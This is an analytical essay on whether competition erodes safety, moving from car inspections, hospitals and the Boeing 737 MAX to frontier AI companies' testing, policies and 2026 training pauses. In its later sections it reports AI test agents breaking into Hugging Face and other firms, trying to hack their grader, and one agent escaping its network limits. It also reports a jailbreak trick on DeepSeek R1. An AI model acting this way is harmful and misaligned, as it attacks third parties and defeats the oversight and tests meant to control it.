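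Barahona and colleagues studied car inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection firms may operate in each area. About half of the areas have only one. They used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare results for the same cars and the same firms before and after a competitor arrived. The pass rate for pollution tests rose from about 90% to 95%, so inspectors rejected about half as many cars. Air pollution in these areas rose by about 20%. The effect was strongest where the existing firm had been a monopoly.

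This is probably the best evidence in these studies that a rival's arrival changes behaviour. It also shows how hard it can be to get both sides to cooperate in a stag hunt. In the model by Barahona and colleagues, two firms would divide the same customers between them whether both were honest or both were lenient, but leniency puts their licences at risk. Each should therefore be willing to stay honest if the other does. In practice, pass rates began rising at least six months before the new competitor opened, presumably because the existing firm expected to need a reputation for easy passes.

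Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single inspection firm, chosen by competitive tender, or assigning drivers to particular stations. A monopoly works for inspections because the inspector gains little from passing a dirty car once its owner can't go elsewhere. The company that held the patent on leaded petrol, by contrast, earned its money from the harmful product itself.

The pass rate for safety checks also rose by about 5 points, even though a driver with bad brakes could be hurt and so ought to want an honest check. People who bear only part of the harm may still prefer a pass to an expensive repair. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents, possibly because drivers learned about the faults anyway and repaired them later or drove more carefully.

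Carmakers have cheated on pollution tests as well. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared cars' actual emissions with the number of similar models on the market and linked stronger competition to more cheating. Buyers couldn't see these emissions, and most of the harm fell on other people.

The closest parallel in AI is an outside evaluator that depends on AI companies for work. If a company can choose its evaluator and switch to another after a bad result, evaluators have the same reason to be lenient that New York's garages had. More competition among evaluators could make them more lenient, unless someone other than the company chose which one to use.

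### English hospitals under two sets of rules

The English health service has tried competition twice, with opposite results for patients. In the first period, from 1991 to the late 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and family doctors, and could negotiate their prices. Buyers could compare prices and waiting times, but the government didn't publish hospitals' death rates until 1999.

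In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage compared hospitals from this period that had rivals nearby with those that didn't, before and after the government changed how much it encouraged competition. Waiting times fell where there was more competition, but more heart-attack patients died. The researchers concluded that hospitals had cut back on the aspects of quality that buyers couldn't see in order to improve the ones buyers could see. In an earlier study of the same market, Propper and colleagues described the effect on deaths as small.

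In 2006 the government let patients choose among several hospitals for planned treatment. It paid every hospital a fixed price for each type of treatment and soon began publishing information about hospital quality online. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper compared hospitals that had rivals nearby with those that didn't, for which the reform could change little. Death rates fell more at hospitals that faced competition, and those hospitals didn't spend more. The heart-attack death rate was roughly 3% lower where market concentration, a standard measure of how few competitors a hospital has, was 10% lower.

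Critics of this research objected that patients don't choose a hospital during a heart attack, because the ambulance takes them to a suitable one nearby. Its defenders answered that heart-attack deaths reflect how well a hospital is run overall, and that a hospital competing for planned operations has a reason to improve its management. This is plausible, but the evidence would be stronger if the deaths were among patients who could choose their hospital.

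The government changed both the pricing and the published information, so comparing the two periods can't show which mattered more. When prices are fixed, a hospital can attract patients only by being better in some way, whereas when they are negotiated, it can win contracts by being cheaper. But inspection prices in Chile are capped too, and competition made inspectors worse there. When prices are fixed, firms compete to provide what their customers want, which is good care at a hospital and a pass at an inspection station.

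Hospitals differ from AI companies in one important way, which is that most of the harm from bad treatment falls on the patient. Still, someone who looked only at waiting times in the first period would have concluded that competition was improving hospitals, and a customer who judges an AI model only by its speed and price could make the same mistake.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a single faulty sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Many pilots didn't know the system existed. The US House transportation committee investigated for 18 months, and its Democratic majority published a report in September 2020 that described several causes.

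One was pressure from Airbus, Boeing's only large rival. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with engines that used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to place a huge order with Airbus. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The change affected how the aircraft handled, which is why it needed MCAS. The report found that Boeing was under great pressure to keep to its schedule and hold down costs. Managers had a clock counting down to the project's deadlines.

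Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid new training requirements, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the new model. At a meeting in 2013, employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead regulators to require more testing and training. This motive is hard to separate from competition. Boeing would have wanted to save this money even without a competitor, but a 737 that needed no retraining also gave airlines a reason not to switch to Airbus.

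Other failures are harder to attribute to competition with Airbus. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds, and didn't tell the regulator about the test. In 2017 it learned that a warning light for disagreement between sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft, but it kept delivering them and planned to fix the light in 2020. Boeing employees also did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf, and in a 2016 company survey 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

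Motivated reasoning could explain why engineers kept the flawed four-second assumption, but it doesn't explain deliberate deception. Withholding the test result suggests that somebody knew the result mattered. In a settlement with prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them.

Airbus is a rough comparison. It faced the same rivalry and also put new engines on an old design, but it had no similar disaster, so competition alone was not enough to cause the crashes. However, Airbus had a simpler problem to solve, because the A320 sits higher off the ground and larger engines fit more easily under its wings. The committee also chose to study Boeing because of the crashes, and it didn't try to estimate how much each cause contributed. Most likely, competition explains the haste and the choice of an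 old design, and Boeing's culture explains why warnings inside the company had so little effect.

Boeing is the most similar of these cases to a frontier AI company. It had very few rivals, sold a product too complex for customers to inspect, and did much of its own safety testing. Airlines cared about crashes but couldn't see the flaw in the 737 MAX. After two crashes exposed it, regulators grounded the aircraft, customers cancelled orders, and Boeing lost about $20 billion. These losses came only after the disasters, and a company would face no such market penalty after a catastrophe that destroyed the market too.

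### What buyers can see and what they suffer

Competition rewards whatever the people who choose the winner care about and can observe. It can improve safety when they can see how safe each option is and would bear the harm themselves, but otherwise it tends to erode safety.

| Case | Who chooses the winner | Can they see the quality? | Do they bear the harm? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
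| Protein structures | Journals and other scientists | Yes | Some do | Faster work of lower quality |
| Pollution tests | Drivers | They can see whether a garage is lenient | Very little | More dirty cars pass |
| Hospitals in the 1990s | Health authorities and family doctors | Only prices and waiting times | Indirectly, through their patients | Shorter waits but more deaths |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Patients and their doctors | Partly | Patients do | Fewer deaths |
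| Boeing 737 MAX | Airlines | Not the dangerous flaw | Yes, along with passengers | Haste that contributed to the flaw |

The protein race shows that making quality visible isn't enough to stop scientists from rushing. Hill points out in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* that the archive displays quality scores on every protein's page. Scientists still rushed because journals gave more credit for being first. Drug designers are harmed by inaccurate structures but have little say in who gets that credit.

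A business that buys an AI coding assistant soon notices if the code it writes doesn't work, and pays for the mistake, so competition should make coding assistants more reliable. But the same business can't easily tell whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and would bear only a tiny part of the harm if it did. Competition could therefore make AI products more dependable in everyday use while making AI companies less careful about catastrophes.

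Publishing comparable safety results would help only if buyers, insurers or governments acted on them. A government could require a good result before a company sells a model, so that safety affected the company's sales even if its customers didn't care about it.

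## What AI companies have done under competition

If competition affects AI companies as it affected Boeing, they are likely to test less as rivals catch up, loosen their safety rules when other companies have looser ones, and stop work only after an accident. Their conduct up to early 2026 largely fits this pattern. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had accidents and stopped some of their most important work, though mostly for only a few weeks.

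### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when the company was well ahead of its rivals. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to test its o3 model.

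One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. A tester with a week would probably have missed them. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process quicker. That is a reasonable answer for dangers it already knows how to look for, but less so for new ones. Testing time shrank along with OpenAI's lead, which fits the competition explanation, although a company may also get faster at testing with practice.

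A rival's success can change a company's plans within days. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten GPT-5 on important tests, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red". According to *AI Roundup 147*, OpenAI delayed work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant so that its staff could improve ChatGPT. Because it delayed products rather than safety measures, the episode is good evidence that OpenAI hurried, but not that it was willing to accept more danger.

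### Safety policies and their clauses about rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards matched the danger. Other leading companies followed with their own versions, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts. These policies began as voluntary promises, and several include exceptions that depend on what rivals do.

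In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous abilities. OpenAI added that if another company released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's.

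Suppose we scored safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's scored 8. If a rival released an equally dangerous system with safeguards of 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 but not to 4. Two companies that both followed this rule couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since each would have to stay above the other. But a careless company with no such rule could lead the others to lower their safeguards almost to its own level. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause.

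In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic similarly said it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build a dangerous system without adequate ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Tan's firms reason the same way when they ignore a danger that will exist whatever they do. Google wrote in its policy that one company's security measures do much less good if others don't adopt them. Under its own policy, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already poses counts for less.

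Anthropic has also loosened its promises. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before any of its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, and Obsolete found that Anthropic's policy still lacked some of the detail promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a later revision of the policy had made the 2023 wording outdated.

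The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic published a third version of its policy without the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. Anthropic argued in the policy that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The company openly says it is responding to rivals, so this doesn't look like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. Competition could still be a convenient reason. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic dropped its last binding commitment, raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public, and then warned that AI might be getting too dangerous to build. That sequence fits the profit explanation as well as the competition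 one, but it doesn't show that investors wanted the pledge gone.

The old pledge gave the people who assess danger a strong reason not to find any, because such a finding would have stopped the business. Without the pledge they can be more candid, but the company is no longer committed to acting on what they find.

### Revenue, share listings and legal form

Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion that July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Reuters reported, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

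Money on this scale gives a company a reason to hurry even without a rival. It also creates some lock-in. By December 2025, OpenAI's data-centre partners were on course for nearly $100 billion of debt, which somebody has to repay from AI sales whether or not the race slows down.

If profit is the main cause, companies that limit the power of investors should behave differently. OpenAI started as a non-profit, and from 2019 its non-profit board controlled a business that capped what investors could earn. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the main investor, and he was back within five days. The board could legally remove him, but it couldn't run the company without its employees. OpenAI was also under non-profit control when it hurried its testing in 2024 and early 2025.

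In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The directors of such a company must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. OpenAI's non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. Anthropic has the same legal form, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave it up in 2024. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, so outsiders whom an accident would harm have no such right.

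These differences explain little of what the companies did. OpenAI's publicly known training pauses all came after it had loosened its structure. Anthropic had the same structure both when it dropped its pledge in February 2026 and when it delayed a model that autumn. Meta, an ordinary company, postponed a model in 2026 over safety and security, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A public purpose may make it harder for shareholders to sue directors who choose caution, but it doesn't force directors to be cautious.

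### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

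Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into a company after a configuration error gave it internet access. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

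Competition may have left less time to check the test environments, but it doesn't explain all of this. OpenAI and Anthropic had believed that their tests could not reach outside computers, and Anthropic found its own break-ins only when it went back and looked. They misjudged the danger rather than knowingly taking a risk. Several companies made this kind of mistake within a few months. They may have shared a blind spot, since they use similar methods and sometimes the same outside testers.

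### The pauses of July to November 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. The table covers the main pauses and delays that the two companies announced or journalists reported. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a reward for success. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

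| Company and date | What stopped, and for how long | Trigger | What continued | What rivals did around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and the hacking ability of the new Astra model | Some other work; Astra's release began on 3 September | xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August; DeepSeek released a test model on 21 August |
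| Anthropic, 31 August | Some riskier training, for several weeks; outside hacking tests; new product features | Break-ins by its own models | Releases, including Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September | OpenAI began to release Astra |
| OpenAI, about 25 September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, with no end date | An agent in training got past its network limits on 20 September | Sales of existing products | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access |
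| OpenAI, 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, with no new date | Its researchers' worries about unauthorised behaviour | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic released two models on 9 November |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic | Smaller research projects and product releases | OpenAI called for shared limits the same day but announced no matching delay |

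Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy over the summer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

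Amodei (2026) explains Anthropic's winter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down enough to build AI safely. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. It will extend the winter delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That decision will be an early test of how it treats such promises now that its shares are publicly traded.

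OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and Brockman write that "competition drives progress", but they also want limits on how far AI surpasses people. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, though Altman and Brockman give no figure for them and don't say who would enforce them. OpenAI also promised to publish a measure of how well its models predict text, so that others could follow the models' progress. Its chief scientist admitted that companies calculate this measure differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

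NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) highlights OpenAI's complaint, made in a statement, that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. That knowledge would matter in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, so the complaint suggests that OpenAI either sees itself in a stag hunt or wants others to think so.

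### Did the race slow down?

Tan predicted that disasters too small to threaten humanity's survival wouldn't slow the race. Within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, the two leading companies had stopped some of their training. He was wrong if that counts as slowing the race, but he looks closer to right if slowing it means making dangerous AI arrive much later.

METR had researchers inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own help accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic didn't stop work completely, but even a company that did so for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before if it worked at double speed the rest of the time.

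Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates with a forecasting model that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues during the delay and pretraining can use better methods when it starts. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The 14-day wait could do more, because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

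Lifland's forecasts are very uncertain, and Amodei disagrees with him about the six-week delay, calling it substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Anthropic's next model may reach customers six weeks late, which matters commercially, while its researchers learn nearly as much as they would have without the delay.

The theoretical models differ most on how rivals respond when a leading company slows down. None of these pauses tests that cleanly. Anthropic paused soon after OpenAI, but it had just discovered break-ins of its own and would probably have paused anyway. Companies prepare releases months in advance, so a launch during a rival's pause doesn't show that anybody sped up in response. PYMNTS contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's haste, but Meta was behind and already had reasons to hurry.

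The clearest example of companies matching each other is on openness. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that OpenAI soon made the same promise. Companies give up much less by doing this than by slowing down. It may still be useful, since companies can sustain a slower pace more easily when they can see what their rivals are doing, as Fudenberg and Koh find.

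### Why the companies held back

The pauses may have required little sacrifice. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position can use the chips it saves on training to serve customers, which would make a pause less painful. But OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and it could presumably have moved chips from training to serving customers without a pause.

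Anthropic's delay seems an even smaller sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's products arrived as usual while a training run that outsiders can't see slipped by six weeks. The article goes a little too far in saying that outsiders have no way to check either the original date or the new one. Evaluators with an employee's access could, although none has yet published such a check. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there would be legally risky.

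Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, but that doesn't show how much, if anything, investors thought the delay would cost, because they had been able to read about it for five weeks. Funds that follow a share index also had to buy the stock that afternoon.

Tech Trenches also finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings often come close to a product launch or a financial event. Anthropic's September essay came ten days before a new model, and its November essay came eleven days after the listing. But Anthropic had five such events between 1 September and 30 November, counting three model release dates, the prospectus and the listing. Of the 91 days in that period, 80 were within eleven days of at least one event, so a warning published on a random day would have had an 88% chance of looking suspicious by this standard.

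Legal exposure better explains the pauses that followed break-ins. Breaking into somebody else's computer is a crime in most countries, and the victims can sue. OpenAI might have claimed that it couldn't have foreseen the July attack, but it couldn't have said the same about a second one. Defenders of markets expect liability to work this way, and it did here because investigators could trace the harm to a company that could pay. Liability doesn't explain why Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, since a model that hasn't been trained can't break into anything.

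Some critics think the companies want rules that will protect them from competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports the charge but thinks Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. The law Amodei now proposes would require testing, resident evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a new frontier model to build better ones. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford these requirements more easily than a challenger.

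The draft bill that Anthropic was privately promoting, which leaked in October, supports the charge less well. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Such a mild rule would not have kept many competitors out. The bill would also have replaced some stricter state laws, so it looks more like an attempt to lighten Anthropic's own burden. In any case, a company that wants to burden its rivals gains little by pausing its own training, unless the pause helps to persuade Congress.

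The best evidence of restraint is that companies have held back finished or nearly finished models that customers would have paid for. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Both companies gave something up, although they could have lost more if they had released the models and either had caused serious damage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fairly summarizes Anthropic's record as sometimes doing the right thing when it requires a sacrifice, and sometimes not.

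### Do companies that are behind take more risk?

Fernández Domingos and Han found only weak evidence that players who fall behind take more risks, but AI companies that are further behind do tend to have weaker safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google got C+ or C, while the other five, including xAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, got D or D−. The grades partly reward companies for publishing documents, which doesn't necessarily make their models safer.

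xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that its competitors normally publish, and added one about a month later. But Google had also published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after it made the model available, when it was among the leaders.

Companies that are behind also have more reason to publish their models' weights, the numbers people need to run a model on their own computers. They can't easily charge for a second-best product, and a free one attracts users. Developers can't recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, five days after it disclosed Muse's break-in. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi publish the weights of many of their models.

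A US government institute tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The R1 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The institute isn't neutral, because it also promotes American AI, and the models it tested are now old. Chinese developers may care less about such safeguards for reasons unrelated to their place in the race, such as different laws at home.

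A weak model with poor safeguards may also be less dangerous than a strong model with good ones. Several of the companies whose models broke into other people's computers in 2026 were leading AI companies, and OpenAI's agents carried out the most elaborate attack. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If so, a danger that appears in an American laboratory could appear within a year in a Chinese model that anybody can download.

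Comparing a company with itself at different times is more informative than comparing it with others. OpenAI tested for months when it had a long lead and for days when it didn't. Anthropic held back Mythos when the company was several months ahead. Both cases are consistent with the idea that a lead makes caution easier. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just after a strong release by Anthropic, so falling behind probably makes restraint harder without preventing it.

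### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump described it as morally binding.

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop models or how capable those models may become, and no Chinese developer signed it. It also lets each company decide whether to pause, so it would not have obliged anyone to match OpenAI's September pause or Anthropic's winter delay.

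The auditors could still make a slower pace easier to sustain if rivals could see their findings. But companies have good commercial reasons to keep them private, and a voluntary accord can't compel companies to share them. The accord also wouldn't give any official the power to stop a training run that an auditor judged unsafe.

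## What the people in the AI race say about it

The White House accord lets AI companies decide how fast to develop AI, and many of their employees say that competition sets the pace. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the risk that AI will soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone can control. The letter says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

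The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Signing didn't commit them or their employers to anything, and the list doesn't show what their other colleagues think.

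In a comment published with the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". "Willing" is more accurate than "able", because a company can slow down alone if it accepts the consequences. Anthropic slowed some of its work later that year without an agreement. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, said he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge would help if the race is a stag hunt, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

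### Why blaming rivals proves little

A company trapped in a race will say that its rivals force it to hurry, but so will one that wants money or glory and needs an excuse. Suppose 90% of trapped companies would say this, and 80% of self-serving ones. If the two kinds seemed equally likely beforehand, hearing it should raise the chance that a company is trapped only from 50% to 53%. Statements that harm the speaker's own interests are more informative. If 30% of trapped companies would make such a statement but only 5% of self-serving ones, hearing it should raise the chance from 50% to 86%.

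Actions can be ambiguous too. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, about two weeks after he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI. This could be hypocrisy, or it could be the behavior of a player in a stag hunt, who might sincerely want everyone to pause while preparing to race in case others don't. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Musk has said that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, he might as well try to be first.

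Not everyone claims to be a reluctant participant. In February 2023 Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Microsoft was far behind Google in search and had a lot to gain by starting a contest.

### Amodei's change of mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for deciding that companies should improve their models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

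Amodei still thinks that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense". The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. This is a good argument about experiments, because six more months with GPT-4 would not have given researchers more time to study the models of 2026. It is less convincing about government, because officials could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

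Amodei therefore rejected a pause in 2023 more because he thought it would be useless than because he thought rivals would overtake Anthropic. He also says that if companies like his don't build AI, authoritarian powers may end up controlling it. But that competition already existed in 2023, and by his account what changed by 2026 was his estimate of the danger.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A sceptic can explain the call more simply by the fact that a company that is ahead has less to fear from a slowdown.

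Self-interest explains Amodei's position in 2023 less clearly. The proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Anthropic's models were weaker, so the company could have used the pause to catch up. But it was also raising money for a much larger model. TechCrunch obtained a pitch to investors from that spring, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". If Anthropic believed this, it had a strong reason not to pause. It also had a reason to exaggerate, because investors commit money sooner when they think they may miss their chance.

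Amodei has blamed money as well as rivals. In a January 2026 essay, according to Quartz, he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". That is an awkward admission for the head of an AI company, although Quartz described the essay as partly an attempt to position Anthropic.

### People who resigned

People who resign usually give up more than people who sign a letter. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, told the BBC that without a slowdown there was a strong chance "we could all die in the immediate future". NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Both men were probably sincere about the danger,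 but they could still be wrong about it, or about why companies race.

People who left OpenAI have also given different explanations. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, blamed the race, writing in January 2025 that even a company that wants to be responsible comes under pressure when others cut corners. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, criticized OpenAI's priorities, saying in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so he presumably thought that a company in the same race could behave better and that competition didn't explain everything.

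Former employees are not a representative sample. Those who resign publicly are likely to be among the most worried, and those who stay often own shares, which gives them a reason to keep their doubts quiet.

### The founders' emails

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024. Court filings and OpenAI's public replies have since disclosed parts of Greg Brockman's diary and emails between the founders. Most of these date from before OpenAI had a product to sell.

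OpenAI's leaders feared a rival from the start, and said so in private. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". But by starting a second well-funded project to build AGI, they helped create the race they were worried about, much as Rotblat helped start work on the atomic bomb because he feared a German one.

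The founders also wrote about money in the same documents. In his 2015 email, Altman proposed a non-profit whose staff would receive start-up-like pay if it succeeded. In 2017 Brockman asked in his diary what would get him to $1 billion. In December 2018 Musk warned his co-founders that without billions of dollars a year they had no chance of being relevant alongside Google. Musk's email shows why the desire for profit is hard to separate from the desire to beat Google, since a founder who wanted to be rich and one who wanted only to beat Google would have courted the same investors.

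The founders were also quick to suspect one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed company structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although they were competing with DeepMind partly to prevent a dictatorship. He asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation. The founders seem to have worried a great deal about who would win, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams give up more safety when there is more of this kind of enmity.

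This distrust kept producing new companies. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk launched xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All of them presented their company as a safer or more trustworthy way to build AI. At most one of these companies can be the safest, so several founders have probably overrated their own. This is some of the better evidence that overconfidence, as well as the structure of the race, has added competitors. It isn't conclusive, because a founder could have been right that the new company was safer than the one it was meant to replace.

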